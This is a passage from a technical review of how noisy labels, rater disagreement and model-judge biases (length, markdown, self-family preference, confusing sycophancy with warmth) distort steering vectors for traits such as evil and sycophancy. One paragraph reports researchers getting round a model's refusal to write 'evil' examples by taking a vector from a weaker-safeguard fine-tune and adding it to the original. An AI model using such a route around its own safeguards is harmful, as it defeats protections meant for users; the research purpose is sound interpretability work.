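Since a trait direction is a difference between two means, one possible repair is to replace each mean with an average that is less sensitive to bad data. Statisticians call this robust mean estimation. The method that worked best here comes from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022). The settings below come from *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) by Anderson and Phillips, who also worked on the steering experiments.

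1. Take half of the activations on one side, split them into ten chunks and average each chunk. The median of the ten averages, taken coordinate by coordinate, is a provisional centre.
2. Discard the activations farthest from this centre. The number to discard depends on how much corruption the researcher expects.
3. Use the remaining activations that did not help set the centre to correct it.

The researcher does this separately for the positive and negative responses, then subtracts as usual. Lee and Valiant proved their guarantee for independent samples from a single distribution, so it does not cover mislabelled data, for which the evidence for the method is experimental.

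With up to 30% random text, the method's vectors steered as well as a vector computed from the good pairs alone. The method also restored most of the steering lost to swapped labels, except when 40% were swapped. Its vectors pointed in about the same direction as the uncorrected ones but were longer. When the added data came from a behaviour with a roughly opposite vector, the method largely prevented both the loss of the intended behaviour and the increase in the other behaviour.

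However, distance from the centre is weak evidence that a label is wrong. With $c = 20$ again and 20% of labels swapped, correctly labelled responses would typically lie about 3.17 times the length of $v$ from the centre, and swapped ones about 3.26 times. Trimming would remove swapped responses only somewhat more often than correct ones. Anderson and Phillips describe a harder case, in which the bad points form a tight cluster no farther from the mean than ordinary points, so that no single point looks unusual but together they shift the mean.

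Correlated behaviours cause a related problem because their examples overlap. When Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues added power-seeking pairs to the wealth-seeking data, the Lee–Valiant method discarded genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers. The resulting vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the uncorrected vector was. The method uses only distances, so it cannot identify which of two overlapping groups shows the intended behaviour. For most pairs of correlated behaviours, however, it reduced steering towards the added behaviour.

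Other robust methods did worse, and most gave almost the same vector as the ordinary difference of means. Quantum entropy scoring, which Anderson and Phillips had found best on artificial data, looks for directions in which the data are more spread out than clean data would be. On the steering data it often found no outliers, probably because activations don't follow the normal distribution the method assumes and have more dimensions than there are training pairs.

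### Ten times as much data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues repeated some experiments with 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 to test whether the problem was a shortage of data. They tested corruption with swapped labels and with data for a behaviour that has an opposing vector. Results varied less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before, and the Lee–Valiant method still repaired only part of it.

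The formula for the corrupted vector explains this, since it contains the share of bad pairs but not their number. With 800 pairs, little random variation probably remained for extra data to remove. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from smaller samples with one computed from 500 pairs. On most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

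### Flipped labels in other classifiers

No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to flip labels and then measure the effect on a trait direction. The closest work tests probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help when labels are noisy. These are networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and tested the probes on correct labels. Probes on the autoencoder features did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression on the activations themselves at any error rate.

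Kantamneni and colleagues measured how well the probes ranked positive examples above negative ones, which is weak evidence about the probes' directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) explains that when probes are trained on 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, many different directions can separate the examples, so accuracy may be high while the direction is mostly noise. That study therefore recomputes each direction on resampled training data and counts it as stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

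The pattern of label errors can greatly affect the accuracy of fine-tuned text classifiers. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) reports results for RoBERTa, a small language model, on a dataset of questions labeled by type. With 40% symmetric noise, where wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, accuracy was 92.3%. With 40% asymmetric noise, where each class's wrong labels fall mostly on one other class, it was 72.8%. At 20% noise, accuracy was almost the same for both patterns (93.5% symmetric, 94.2% asymmetric).

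Language models' errors are also spread unevenly. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), labels from Llama-3-70B had about the same overall error rate as labels with artificial noise, but their accuracy varied more from class to class. A single error rate is therefore a poor description of a model judge, although with only two classes, unequal error rates alone would not change the direction of a difference of means.

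### From swapped labels to disagreeing raters

Random swaps are a reasonable model of slips and misclicks. But most real disagreement is probably about borderline responses, which may show the trait more weakly or in a different way. If the average difference within the swapped pairs points the same way as $v$ but is half as long, swapping 20% of all pairs leaves 80% of the vector's length, compared with 60% for random swaps. If it is as long as $v$ but 60 degrees away from it, the same swaps turn the vector by 23 degrees. So we can't apply the 10–20% tolerance to raters unless we know which responses they disagree about.

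Adding data for another behaviour is closer to what happens when raters use a trait word in different senses. Two senses of "sycophancy" would probably be related, like power seeking and wealth seeking. Mixing them should then change the vector's direction only slightly, but the robust average is also unreliable when the behaviours are related. If the senses were opposed, as parts of empathy seem to be, the robust average would probably work better because it would discard the examples that fit only the minority's sense, though this would correct the vector only if the minority was wrong.

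A robust average also can't correct for examples that raters consistently leave out. Anderson and Phillips found that removing good points causes a persistent error that is hard to avoid with any method they tried. If raters never label feigned innocence as manipulative, for instance, the positive group contains no examples of it.

Every measurement in the steering experiments relies on a clean vector. The researchers had one because each dataset specifies which answer shows the behaviour. For a trait such as wisdom, someone would first have to decide whose labels count as clean.

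## Experiments that change the judge or the way the trait is elicited

Researchers can compare two judges without knowing which labels are correct by extracting the direction once with each judge and measuring the angle between the two directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this and found that the choice of judge made little difference, while the kind of text in which the model acted out the trait made a much larger one.

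### Swapping the judge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company, and left the prompts, cut-offs and layers unchanged. For all four traits, the vectors obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, an angle of no more than 22 degrees. They conclude that the directions are robust to the choice of judge.

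This is what one would expect from their design, in which the prompts supply the labels and the judge only filters. A new judge can change the vector only through continuations that one judge keeps and the other discards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report how many there were, but the cosines give a rough idea. If two vectors each come from $n$ responses per side, and a share $s$ of those responses is common to both, their expected cosine is about

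$$\cos \approx \frac{1 + s\,c/n}{1 + c/n}$$

where $c$ again measures how much responses vary within a class. For evil, the researchers compared the judges in three text formats, which differed widely in how many pairs of continuations passed the filter. The last column assumes that each format started with 100 pairs, that $c = 20$, and that the judges disagreed at random.

| Format | Pairs that passed | Cosine between the judges' vectors | Implied share of responses in common |
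|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 0.994 | 97% |
| Narration | 28% | 0.983 | 96% |
| Dialogue | 14% | 0.928 | 88% |

The cosine was lowest in the format with the fewest surviving pairs, where each disputed continuation counts for most.

A high cosine can hide more disagreements between judges if those disagreements follow a pattern. In an earlier example, raters put every gentle response in the negative group, which tilted the direction by 22 degrees. If a judge with the same bias only discards the gentle positives and leaves the negatives alone, the tilt is 11 degrees and the cosine with an unbiased judge's vector is 0.98. This judge would easily pass the test even though it rejects a fifth of the positive examples for the wrong reason.

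Changing the judge affected the steering results more than it affected the vectors. With GPT-4.1-mini, the dialogue vector had the smallest average effect, raising the evil score by 9.9 points, against 12.8 for description and 12.2 for narration. With DeepSeek, the dialogue vector had the largest effect, with an average score of 21.0, against 15.9 for description and 15.3 for narration. DeepSeek replaced GPT-4.1-mini as both filter and scorer, so either role could explain the reversal, but the two judges' vectors were so similar that the scoring probably accounts for much of it.

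### Changing the format

In the usual description format, the model reads a character sketch of Alex and continues from an opening. In the dialogue format, it reads short scenes in which Alex gives malicious or decent advice, then writes his next line in a new scene. In the narration format, it reads a few example stories, then continues a neutral scenario as another story.

The evil vectors from these formats all had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but they still steered the model in each other's formats. The table gives the average rise in the evil score, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, from a starting level of 1 to 2 points out of 100.

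| Source of the vector | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three pooled | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

Every effect was statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on narration. Another vector worked better on dialogue than the dialogue vector did. On Apertus-8B, the second model in the study, the cosines between formats were also below 0.5, but each format's own vector produced the highest score in that format. The Apertus vectors may therefore encode some of the format as well as the trait.

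The vectors also brought out different forms of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the steered texts into the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four types. In OLMo, harm as a means to an end was the most common type for every vector. The description vector produced more attacks by people whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and almost no sadism. But in Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism and more attacks from wounded pride, so the same format can bring out different types in different models. The human check of GPT-4.1's sorting was small, with only seven texts about harm for a moral cause, of which GPT-4.1 classified four correctly.

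Changing the format had a larger effect than changing the judge partly because it replaced every text on both sides of the subtraction. Two formats share no responses, so $s = 0$, and even if both had the same underlying direction, the expected cosine would be

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + c/n_1)(1 + c/n_2)}}$$

The next table compares this with the measured cosines, again assuming 100 pairs per format before filtering. The vectors behind the measured cosines differed in judge as well as format.

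| Formats | Measured cosine | Expected if $c = 20$ | Expected if $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and narration | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Description and dialogue | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Narration and dialogue | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Chance alone could explain most of the gap between dialogue and the other two formats if responses vary as much as was assumed in earlier examples, but if they vary less, most of the gap is real. The split-half check described earlier could show which is true. Without it, the low cosines are weaker evidence of three different evil directions than they appear.

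### What the judge test leaves open

The cosines of 0.93 and above were measured with labels taken from prompts, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if the labels came from ratings. In that case, a response that two judges dispute would move from one labeled group to the other instead of dropping out, which would double the tilt in the gentle-response example. *The Assistant Axis* and *Neural Transparency* also take their labels from prompts, so repeating the test on their pipelines would not show the effect of using ratings either.

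Human raters may also agree less with the model judges than the judges agree with each other. On flattery, Huang and colleagues' judges agreed well with each other but poorly with people. So a vector filtered by human raters might be further from both judges' vectors than those vectors are from each other.

Finally, people disagree much less about the four traits than about wisdom, and the prompts make the traits obvious. In one prompt for evil, every action Alex takes is calculated to make others suffer. A prompt for wisdom would have to specify one meaning of the word, and two judges given that meaning could produce almost identical vectors. Neither judge would represent a reader who means something else by wisdom, such as the one who finds the moving-in reply evasive.

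### Judges that score the steered text

Zeng and colleagues compared judges after the vectors were finished. Their main judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models they studied. To avoid having it score its own outputs, they steered a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and had both gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the results. The two judges' scores varied similarly across layers and steering strengths. Zeng and colleagues describe this similarity as qualitative and give no agreement coefficient.

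Similar curves support using gpt-oss-20b to find roughly where steering works. They don't show that the judges agree on individual responses, because each point on a curve is an average. The comparison also covers only three of the study's 53 traits. None of the three is a clinical trait, such as excessive validation, and judges seem more likely to differ on those. Even small differences between judges could change how the study classifies traits, because the classification depends partly on whether steering raises the score by 10 points. When Zeng and colleagues moved that cut-off to 5 or 15, as many as 10 traits per model changed category. A judge that recorded gains 5 points larger or smaller would have the same effect as moving the cut-off.

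*PERSONA* (2026) reports closer agreement for ten personality traits, such as compassionate, careless and self-interested. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses at four steering strengths. For any trait and strength, their average scores differed by at most 3.4 points out of 100. Three experts with doctorates in AI or sociology then rated 200 responses on a five-point scale without knowing how strongly the model had been steered. The average correlation between the experts' mean rating and the judge's score was 0.91 for both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude.

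This correlation is high partly because the responses ranged from strong suppression of a trait to strong amplification, and the extremes are easy to tell apart. Suppose steering strength accounts for 85% of the variance in both sets of scores, and the judge and experts agree perfectly about its average effect. A correlation of only 0.4 among responses at the same strength would then give an overall correlation of $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.91$. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because the correlation was still 0.89 for the self-interested trait, which steering changed much less than most. Knowing how well the experts agreed with one another would help in interpreting the 0.91, but *PERSONA* reports only the standard deviations of their ratings.

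### Changing who writes the prompts, or who plays the part

Since the prompts supply the labels, the choice of writer could matter more than the choice of judge. *PERSONA* tests this with four models as writers, ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. Llama-3-8B, steered with the resulting vectors, scored 9.60 out of 10 on a personality benchmark when Claude wrote the prompts and 8.93 when the smallest model did. Both scores are higher than the 8.39 from simply prompting the model to show the trait.

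So a small model can write usable prompts. But *PERSONA* doesn't report cosines between the vectors, and quite different directions can produce similar benchmark scores. The prompt writers also worked from the same trait definitions. A stronger test of disagreement would give them different definitions of the same word, for example by defining compassion as warmth for one and as practical help for another.

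Sometimes the model under study won't act out the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to write positive examples, so they had nothing to subtract the negative examples from. They instead extracted a vector from a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards and added it to the original model, whose evil score then reached 61.6 out of 100. They don't claim that this vector is the original model's one harmful direction, and they had no vector from that model to compare it with.

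The role a model plays can also affect the direction. Most researchers extract trait vectors from the model in its ordinary assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted them again after prompting the model to play other roles. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the role, and the differences were consistent across traits and roles. They also corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered the model and detected the trait. A direction extracted from the assistant role may therefore miss the same trait when the model plays another role.

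*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes on activations from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. It found a vector that different roles do seem to share, and that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations. A preference is not a behavioural trait, so the two results are compatible. The labels were also the model's own choices, so the study did not need to find raters who agreed.

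### How high a cosine has to be

No single cosine threshold determines whether two vectors count as the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional space, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.45 between two evil vectors is very high by that standard. But it is lower than the 0.80 that Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues found between their vectors for two different behaviours, power seeking and coordination with other AIs.

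For judges, a better standard is the split-half cosine under one judge, which compares vectors computed from two separate halves of the responses. If two judges' vectors, each computed from a different half, are about as similar, the judges' disagreement has no visible effect at that sample size. If they are clearly less similar, the judges are selecting or labelling responses by different features. Vectors computed from mostly the same responses, as in the DeepSeek comparison, should be more similar than vectors from separate halves because they share much of their sampling error.

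Vectors with a low cosine between them can still steer similarly. Suppose three vectors of equal length each consist of the same shared component plus a separate component, and all these components are perpendicular to one another. If the vectors' pairwise cosine is 0.45, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.45} = 0.67$ with the shared component. If only the shared component affects the evil score, all three will steer equally well. The vectors from the three formats could be related in this way, and their separate components could include both sampling error and features of the format.

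### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can't recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

The Jacobian $J$ gives the rate at which each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $Ju = 0$ for some direction $u$, moving the activation along $u$ doesn't change the scores, and $J(v+u) = Jv$. The vectors $v$ and $v+u$ then steer identically, although they can point in very different directions. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$ and twice as long, the cosine between $v$ and $v+u$ is 0.45.

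The algebra is correct, but it is unclear how many inert directions a real model has. $J$ changes with the prompt, so $u$ must have no effect on any prompt's output, but the proof assumes that $J$ has the same inert directions for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find that activations barely vary in most directions. With one activation per prompt, though, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, however many the model uses. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions in which activations don't vary are the ones that don't affect the outputs.

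Their experiments used two small models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. In one test, they added a random perpendicular vector to $v$ and measured the change in trait scores as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. But the added vector had a length of 1, and they don't report the length of $v$. If $v$ was ten times as long, the addition turned it by only 6 degrees.

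Another test matched the vectors' lengths and compared their effects on the next-token logits. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering with $v$ did in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. Together, the tests suggest that a vector can change a model's output a great deal without changing its score for one trait. A judge that scores only the intended trait could therefore miss most of what a vector does.

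Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. Cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference in trait scores never exceeded a d of 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, and their trait scores differed by a d of 0.19. Two vectors that both steer weakly would also give similar scores, and the comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include unsteered text. With 100 test prompts, each d also has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so the true differences could be larger.

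In a further test with the perpendicular vector, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers for complex traits, but extra noise alone should make d smaller, because d divides by the standard deviation. The claim that the vectors are equivalent is therefore weakest for two traits on which raters might also disagree.

Successful steering alone does not show that a vector represents the trait in the sense its raters intended. If two groups of raters mean different things by "wisdom", both of their vectors might raise a judge's wisdom score, and researchers could not tell from the score which meaning each vector represents. A given set of labelled activations yields exactly one difference-of-means vector, but other vectors can have a similar effect, so it remains uncertain whether that vector is how the model represents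 the trait.

Vectors that steer the model the same way can also behave differently as detectors. A detector scores a response by taking the dot product of its activation $a$ with the vector, so replacing $v$ with $v+u$ adds $a \cdot u$ to the score. Suppose adding $u$ doesn't change the model's output, but $a \cdot u$ varies with the length of the response. Then steering with $v$ or $v+u$ would give the same text, but the two detectors' scores would differ by an amount that depends on length. So detectors built from two judges' vectors could flag different conversations even if the vectors have the same effect in every steering test.

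## What model judges favour, and how it enters a direction

Recent audits find that most model judges prefer formatted text, some prefer longer text, and judges can favour text from their own model family. A judge can also mistake one trait for a similar one, such as enthusiasm for sycophancy. How much of this enters a trait direction depends on whether the favoured feature differs between the two groups of responses used to extract it, and on whether the judge labels, filters or scores those responses. Most of the audits measured judgements of overall quality, so their numbers may not apply to trait labels.

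### Length and formatting

Researchers reported in 2023 that model judges favoured longer answers, and newer audits disagree about whether they still do. Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another set, both answers had the same content, but one was in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other was in plain prose. Each bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

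| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance could move a length score by up to 0.28 either way, so only Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured length. More judges favoured markdown, and more strongly, but people mostly don't share this preference. On 30 of the pairs, two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

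Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including the three with the highest length scores in the table. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and no correlation exceeded 0.011. They warn that they used only one rubric. It is also odd that all 21 correlations are so close to zero, because with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction. Soumik's padded answers isolate length better and are the stronger evidence.

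### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small open models, used as judges, with nine human annotators. All of them scored the same 300 answers for quality from 0 to 100. The average correlation between any two annotators was 0.967, which is unusually high for quality ratings, so human inconsistency can't explain much of the disagreement with the judges.

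Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average human score.

The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53. If they had nothing in common except what each shared with the annotators, that correlation would be about $0.275 \times 0.340 = 0.09$. The judges therefore shared some standard that the nine annotators did not. Their detailed rubric may account for some of it. Length does not, because its correlations with the two judges' scores were weak and in opposite directions. Checking these judges only for known biases, or only for consistency, would not have revealed that their standard differed from the annotators'.

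### Scoring too high or too low

A judge's strictness or leniency does little harm to a trait direction only if it is the same for every response. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three model judges scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. On 300 of the results that three professional linguists also scored, the judges' scores averaged 0.21 points lower than the linguists'. Burkert and colleagues describe this as a constant offset that doesn't affect how models rank.

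If the judges' scores differed from the linguists' by a constant offset, a judge's cut-off of 3 would correspond to 3.21 on the linguists' scale. The judges and linguists would then differ only in degree, and the trait direction would stay the same if the activation changes in proportion to the trait.

But 0.21 is an average over three groups of languages. The judges scored 0.29 lower than the linguists for the languages with the most online text, 0.35 lower for the middle group, and no lower for those with the least. Each group had 100 results and scores typically differed by about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation between groups. With a single cut-off, the judges would accept relatively more results from the group with the least text than the linguists would. A direction built from the judges' labels could pick up whatever else distinguishes those results.

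Tiwari's judges were lenient: on average, Llama scored answers 23 points above the annotators and Qwen 10 points above. If Llama's 23 points were a constant offset, a cut-off of 50 on its scores would accept answers that people score at 27. But a constant offset doesn't change a correlation, so it can't explain why these judges' scores correlated so weakly with people's.

### Text from the judge's own family

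Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. When they compared different judges on the same answers, Qwen's and Yi's judges each supported their own family 7.6 percentage points more than other judges did. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is less reliable, because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so on this measure Qwen's judge looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi's not at all (−0.004).

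Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They gave this text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. Adjusting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Most researchers extract a trait direction from a single model's responses, so a judge's preference for that model's family can't separate the positive group from the negative one. A preference for predictable text could separate them, because some of the model's responses are more predictable than others. For example, a model judging empathy might favour stock phrases of sympathy over an unusual reply that shows more understanding.

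The judges in *M-GATE* favoured models from their own maker by only 0.025 points on the five-point scale. Most of the judges' prompts stated exactly what meaning the translation had to preserve, which may have left less room for such preferences.

### Sycophancy and warmth, wisdom and hedging

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy often looks the same as politeness, empathy or rapport, so visible behaviour is an unreliable guide to it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model's agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. If the claim is true, the same words are genuine agreement, so a labeller can't apply this definition from the response alone. The definition leaves little to a judge's taste, but it works only for questions with known answers and couldn't be used to judge praise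 of a business idea.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides the clearest sign that model judges confuse sycophancy with warmth. People rated conversations with two chatbots, one prompted to be highly sycophantic and the other less so. They used a five-point scale for three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Three models then rated all 838 conversations on the same items. The table gives the difference between the two chatbots' average ratings.

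| Facet | People, in two studies | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76, 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65, 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42, 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

The differences in the models' scores were larger than those in people's scores on every facet, and four to five times as large for excitement. A likely explanation is a halo effect, where an overall impression of sycophancy raises the score on every item. The models also had examples for each point on the scale, which may have spread out their scores, but this alone wouldn't explain why excitement stands out.

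People trusted a chatbot more when they found it excited and less when they found it obsequious. If a judge scores both as sycophancy, a sycophancy direction extracted using its scores will also contain enthusiasm, and steering against that direction will remove a quality that users like.

Some of the overlap between warmth and sycophancy is real, though. The models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* agreed with users' false beliefs more often after warmth training, which raised their error rate on such questions by 11 percentage points. A sycophancy direction could therefore contain some warmth even if every label were right.

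Judges can also overlook gentle sycophancy. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two model judges disagreed about 530 replies from AI tutors, and the researchers decided that 520 of them were sycophantic. The ambiguous replies could combine reassurance, hedging, partial concession and correction. Because the missed cases share these features, the leniency changes which kinds of sycophancy are labelled, as well as how much. A direction built from such labels would lean towards blatant sycophancy, just as the manipulation direction in an earlier example leaned towards anger when raters missed feigned innocence.

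There is less evidence about confident and hedged wording. Markdown was the only aspect of style Soumik tested, and Awuni and colleagues note that their measure of style doesn't capture hedging. A judge that scored hedging as wisdom might label the moving-in reply wise because it makes no recommendation, and give the same label to an equally cautious but useless reply. Researchers could test for this with pairs of replies that give the same advice, one worded confidently and the other hedged.

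### What each bias does to labels, filters and scores

| Bias | When the judge labels | When it filters | When it scores steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long or formatted text | Tilts the direction towards that feature | Usually tilts it less, because the instructions set the labels | Rewards vectors that add the feature |
| Uniformly strict or lenient | Moves the threshold | Moves the cut-offs | Cancels in a comparison with unsteered text, unless scores reach the end of the scale |
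| Prefers its own family | Matters if the responses come from several models | Matters in the same case | Distorts comparisons between models |
| Confuses the trait with a neighbour | Adds the neighbour to the direction | Drops positives that lack the neighbour | Counts the neighbour as success |
| Prefers the response shown first | Adds random errors if the order is random | No effect if it scores responses singly | No effect if it scores responses singly |

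A filter's effect also depends on whether it applies the same rule to the positive and negative examples. A trait filter keeps high-scoring positives and low-scoring negatives. If the judge favours length, the remaining positives are longer on average and the remaining negatives shorter, and both changes shift the direction towards length. A coherence filter keeps high scorers in both groups, so a preference for length makes both longer and its effect on the direction largely cancels out.

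Pairing responses to the same question cancels any bias that depends only on the question. Suppose a judge's score is

$$s = T + \beta L + g$$

where $T$ is the trait, $L$ is length and $g$ is whatever the judge adds or subtracts because of the question, such as extra leniency for one language. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes $g$ but not length:

$$\Delta s = \Delta T + \beta\,\Delta L$$

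If the answer with the higher score becomes the positive example, and the differences are normally distributed and independent, the length component of the direction divided by its trait component is

$$b = \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta L)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta T)}$$

Pairing can therefore increase the tilt. With $\beta = 0.5$ and unpaired responses that vary equally in sycophancy and length, the tilt is 27 degrees, as in the earlier example. Suppose that half of the variance in sycophancy comes from the question, because some questions invite flattery, while length doesn't depend on the question. Pairing removes that half and leaves the variance in length unchanged, so $b$ rises to 1 and the tilt to 45 degrees. If the question instead accounts for half of the variance in length and none in sycophancy, pairing reduces the tilt to 14 degrees.

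### One judge for selecting and scoring

In an earlier example, a judge that favoured length (judge A) both labelled the responses and scored the steered text, and it overrated the vector derived from its labels by 12%. No other vector applied at the same strength could get a higher score from A, because A's scores rise fastest along the direction its labels produce.

The next table shows how much one unit of steering increases the score, and adds a second judge, B, that favours formatting as strongly as A favours length.

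| Vector | Scored by A | Scored by B | Actual increase in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's labels | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| From B's labels | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| True trait direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each judge rates its own vector 25% above the other's, although the two vectors are equally good. A researcher who uses the judge's scores to choose a layer or a steering strength will also tend to choose settings that add the favoured feature. Subbiah and colleagues chose their settings this way, and used the same judge to filter and to score.

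Scoring with a different judge removes the inflation only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's bias. Researchers can check for circularity by extracting one vector with judge A and another with judge B, then having both judges score both vectors. As in the study of family preference, the comparison should keep the vector fixed and change the judge, because A's vector might really be better than B's. For each vector, researchers subtract the other judge's score from the score given by the judge used to extract it. They then add the two differences, which cancels any general leniency. The sum is 0.45 in the table and would be zero without circularity.

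### Cheaper remedies and their costs

Better prompts reduce judges' biases a little. When Soumik asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, the preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini Pro. No prompt or voting method reduced length bias in every model. Showing each pair in both orders, and calling it a tie if the verdict changes, doubles the number of calls. On a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, it also lowered agreement with the correct answers by up to 11 percentage points, because correct verdicts became ties. These ties matter less when extracting a trait direction, because the researcher can drop the tied pairs.

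For formatting, a simpler remedy is to strip the markdown before the judge reads the response. The labels then can't depend on bold type or headings, even if the activations come from the formatted original.

Length can't be stripped out in this way, but a researcher can match each positive response with a negative one of the same length. This removes the length component but discards the responses that have no match, which would be about 30% of them for the judge with the 27-degree tilt. If length affects the activation linearly, regressing the activation on both the label and the length removes the same component without discarding any data. Both methods correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. They also remove any part of the trait that really is a matter of length, such as thoroughness in advice.

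Removing a known bias direction from the finished vector is riskier. The researcher estimates a length or warmth direction $u$ of length 1 from other texts and subtracts the vector's component along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

This works if $u$ is perpendicular to the true trait direction. Suppose instead that the warmth and sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.5, and that using a biased judge yields the sycophancy direction plus half the warmth direction. The resulting vector is 19 degrees from the true sycophancy direction, and removing its warmth component increases the angle to 30 degrees.

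Using judges from several families multiplies the cost and evens out only the biases that differ between them. If a random one of Soumik's five judges labelled each pair, the length bias would be 0.18, well below Llama's 0.44. The preference for markdown would still be 0.53, because four of the five share it. When the responses come from several model families, a panel with one judge from each family balances the judges' preferences for their own family's responses. Awuni and colleagues found that unbalanced panels gave a different result from a balanced one in 18.5% of comparisons.

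Adding more judges does little to improve agreement with human raters if the judges share a standard that people don't. Averaging the scores of Tiwari's two judges would give a correlation of 0.35 with the human scores, compared with 0.34 for the better judge alone. Averaging an unlimited number of judges like these two, and just as similar to one another, would raise it to only 0.42.

### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

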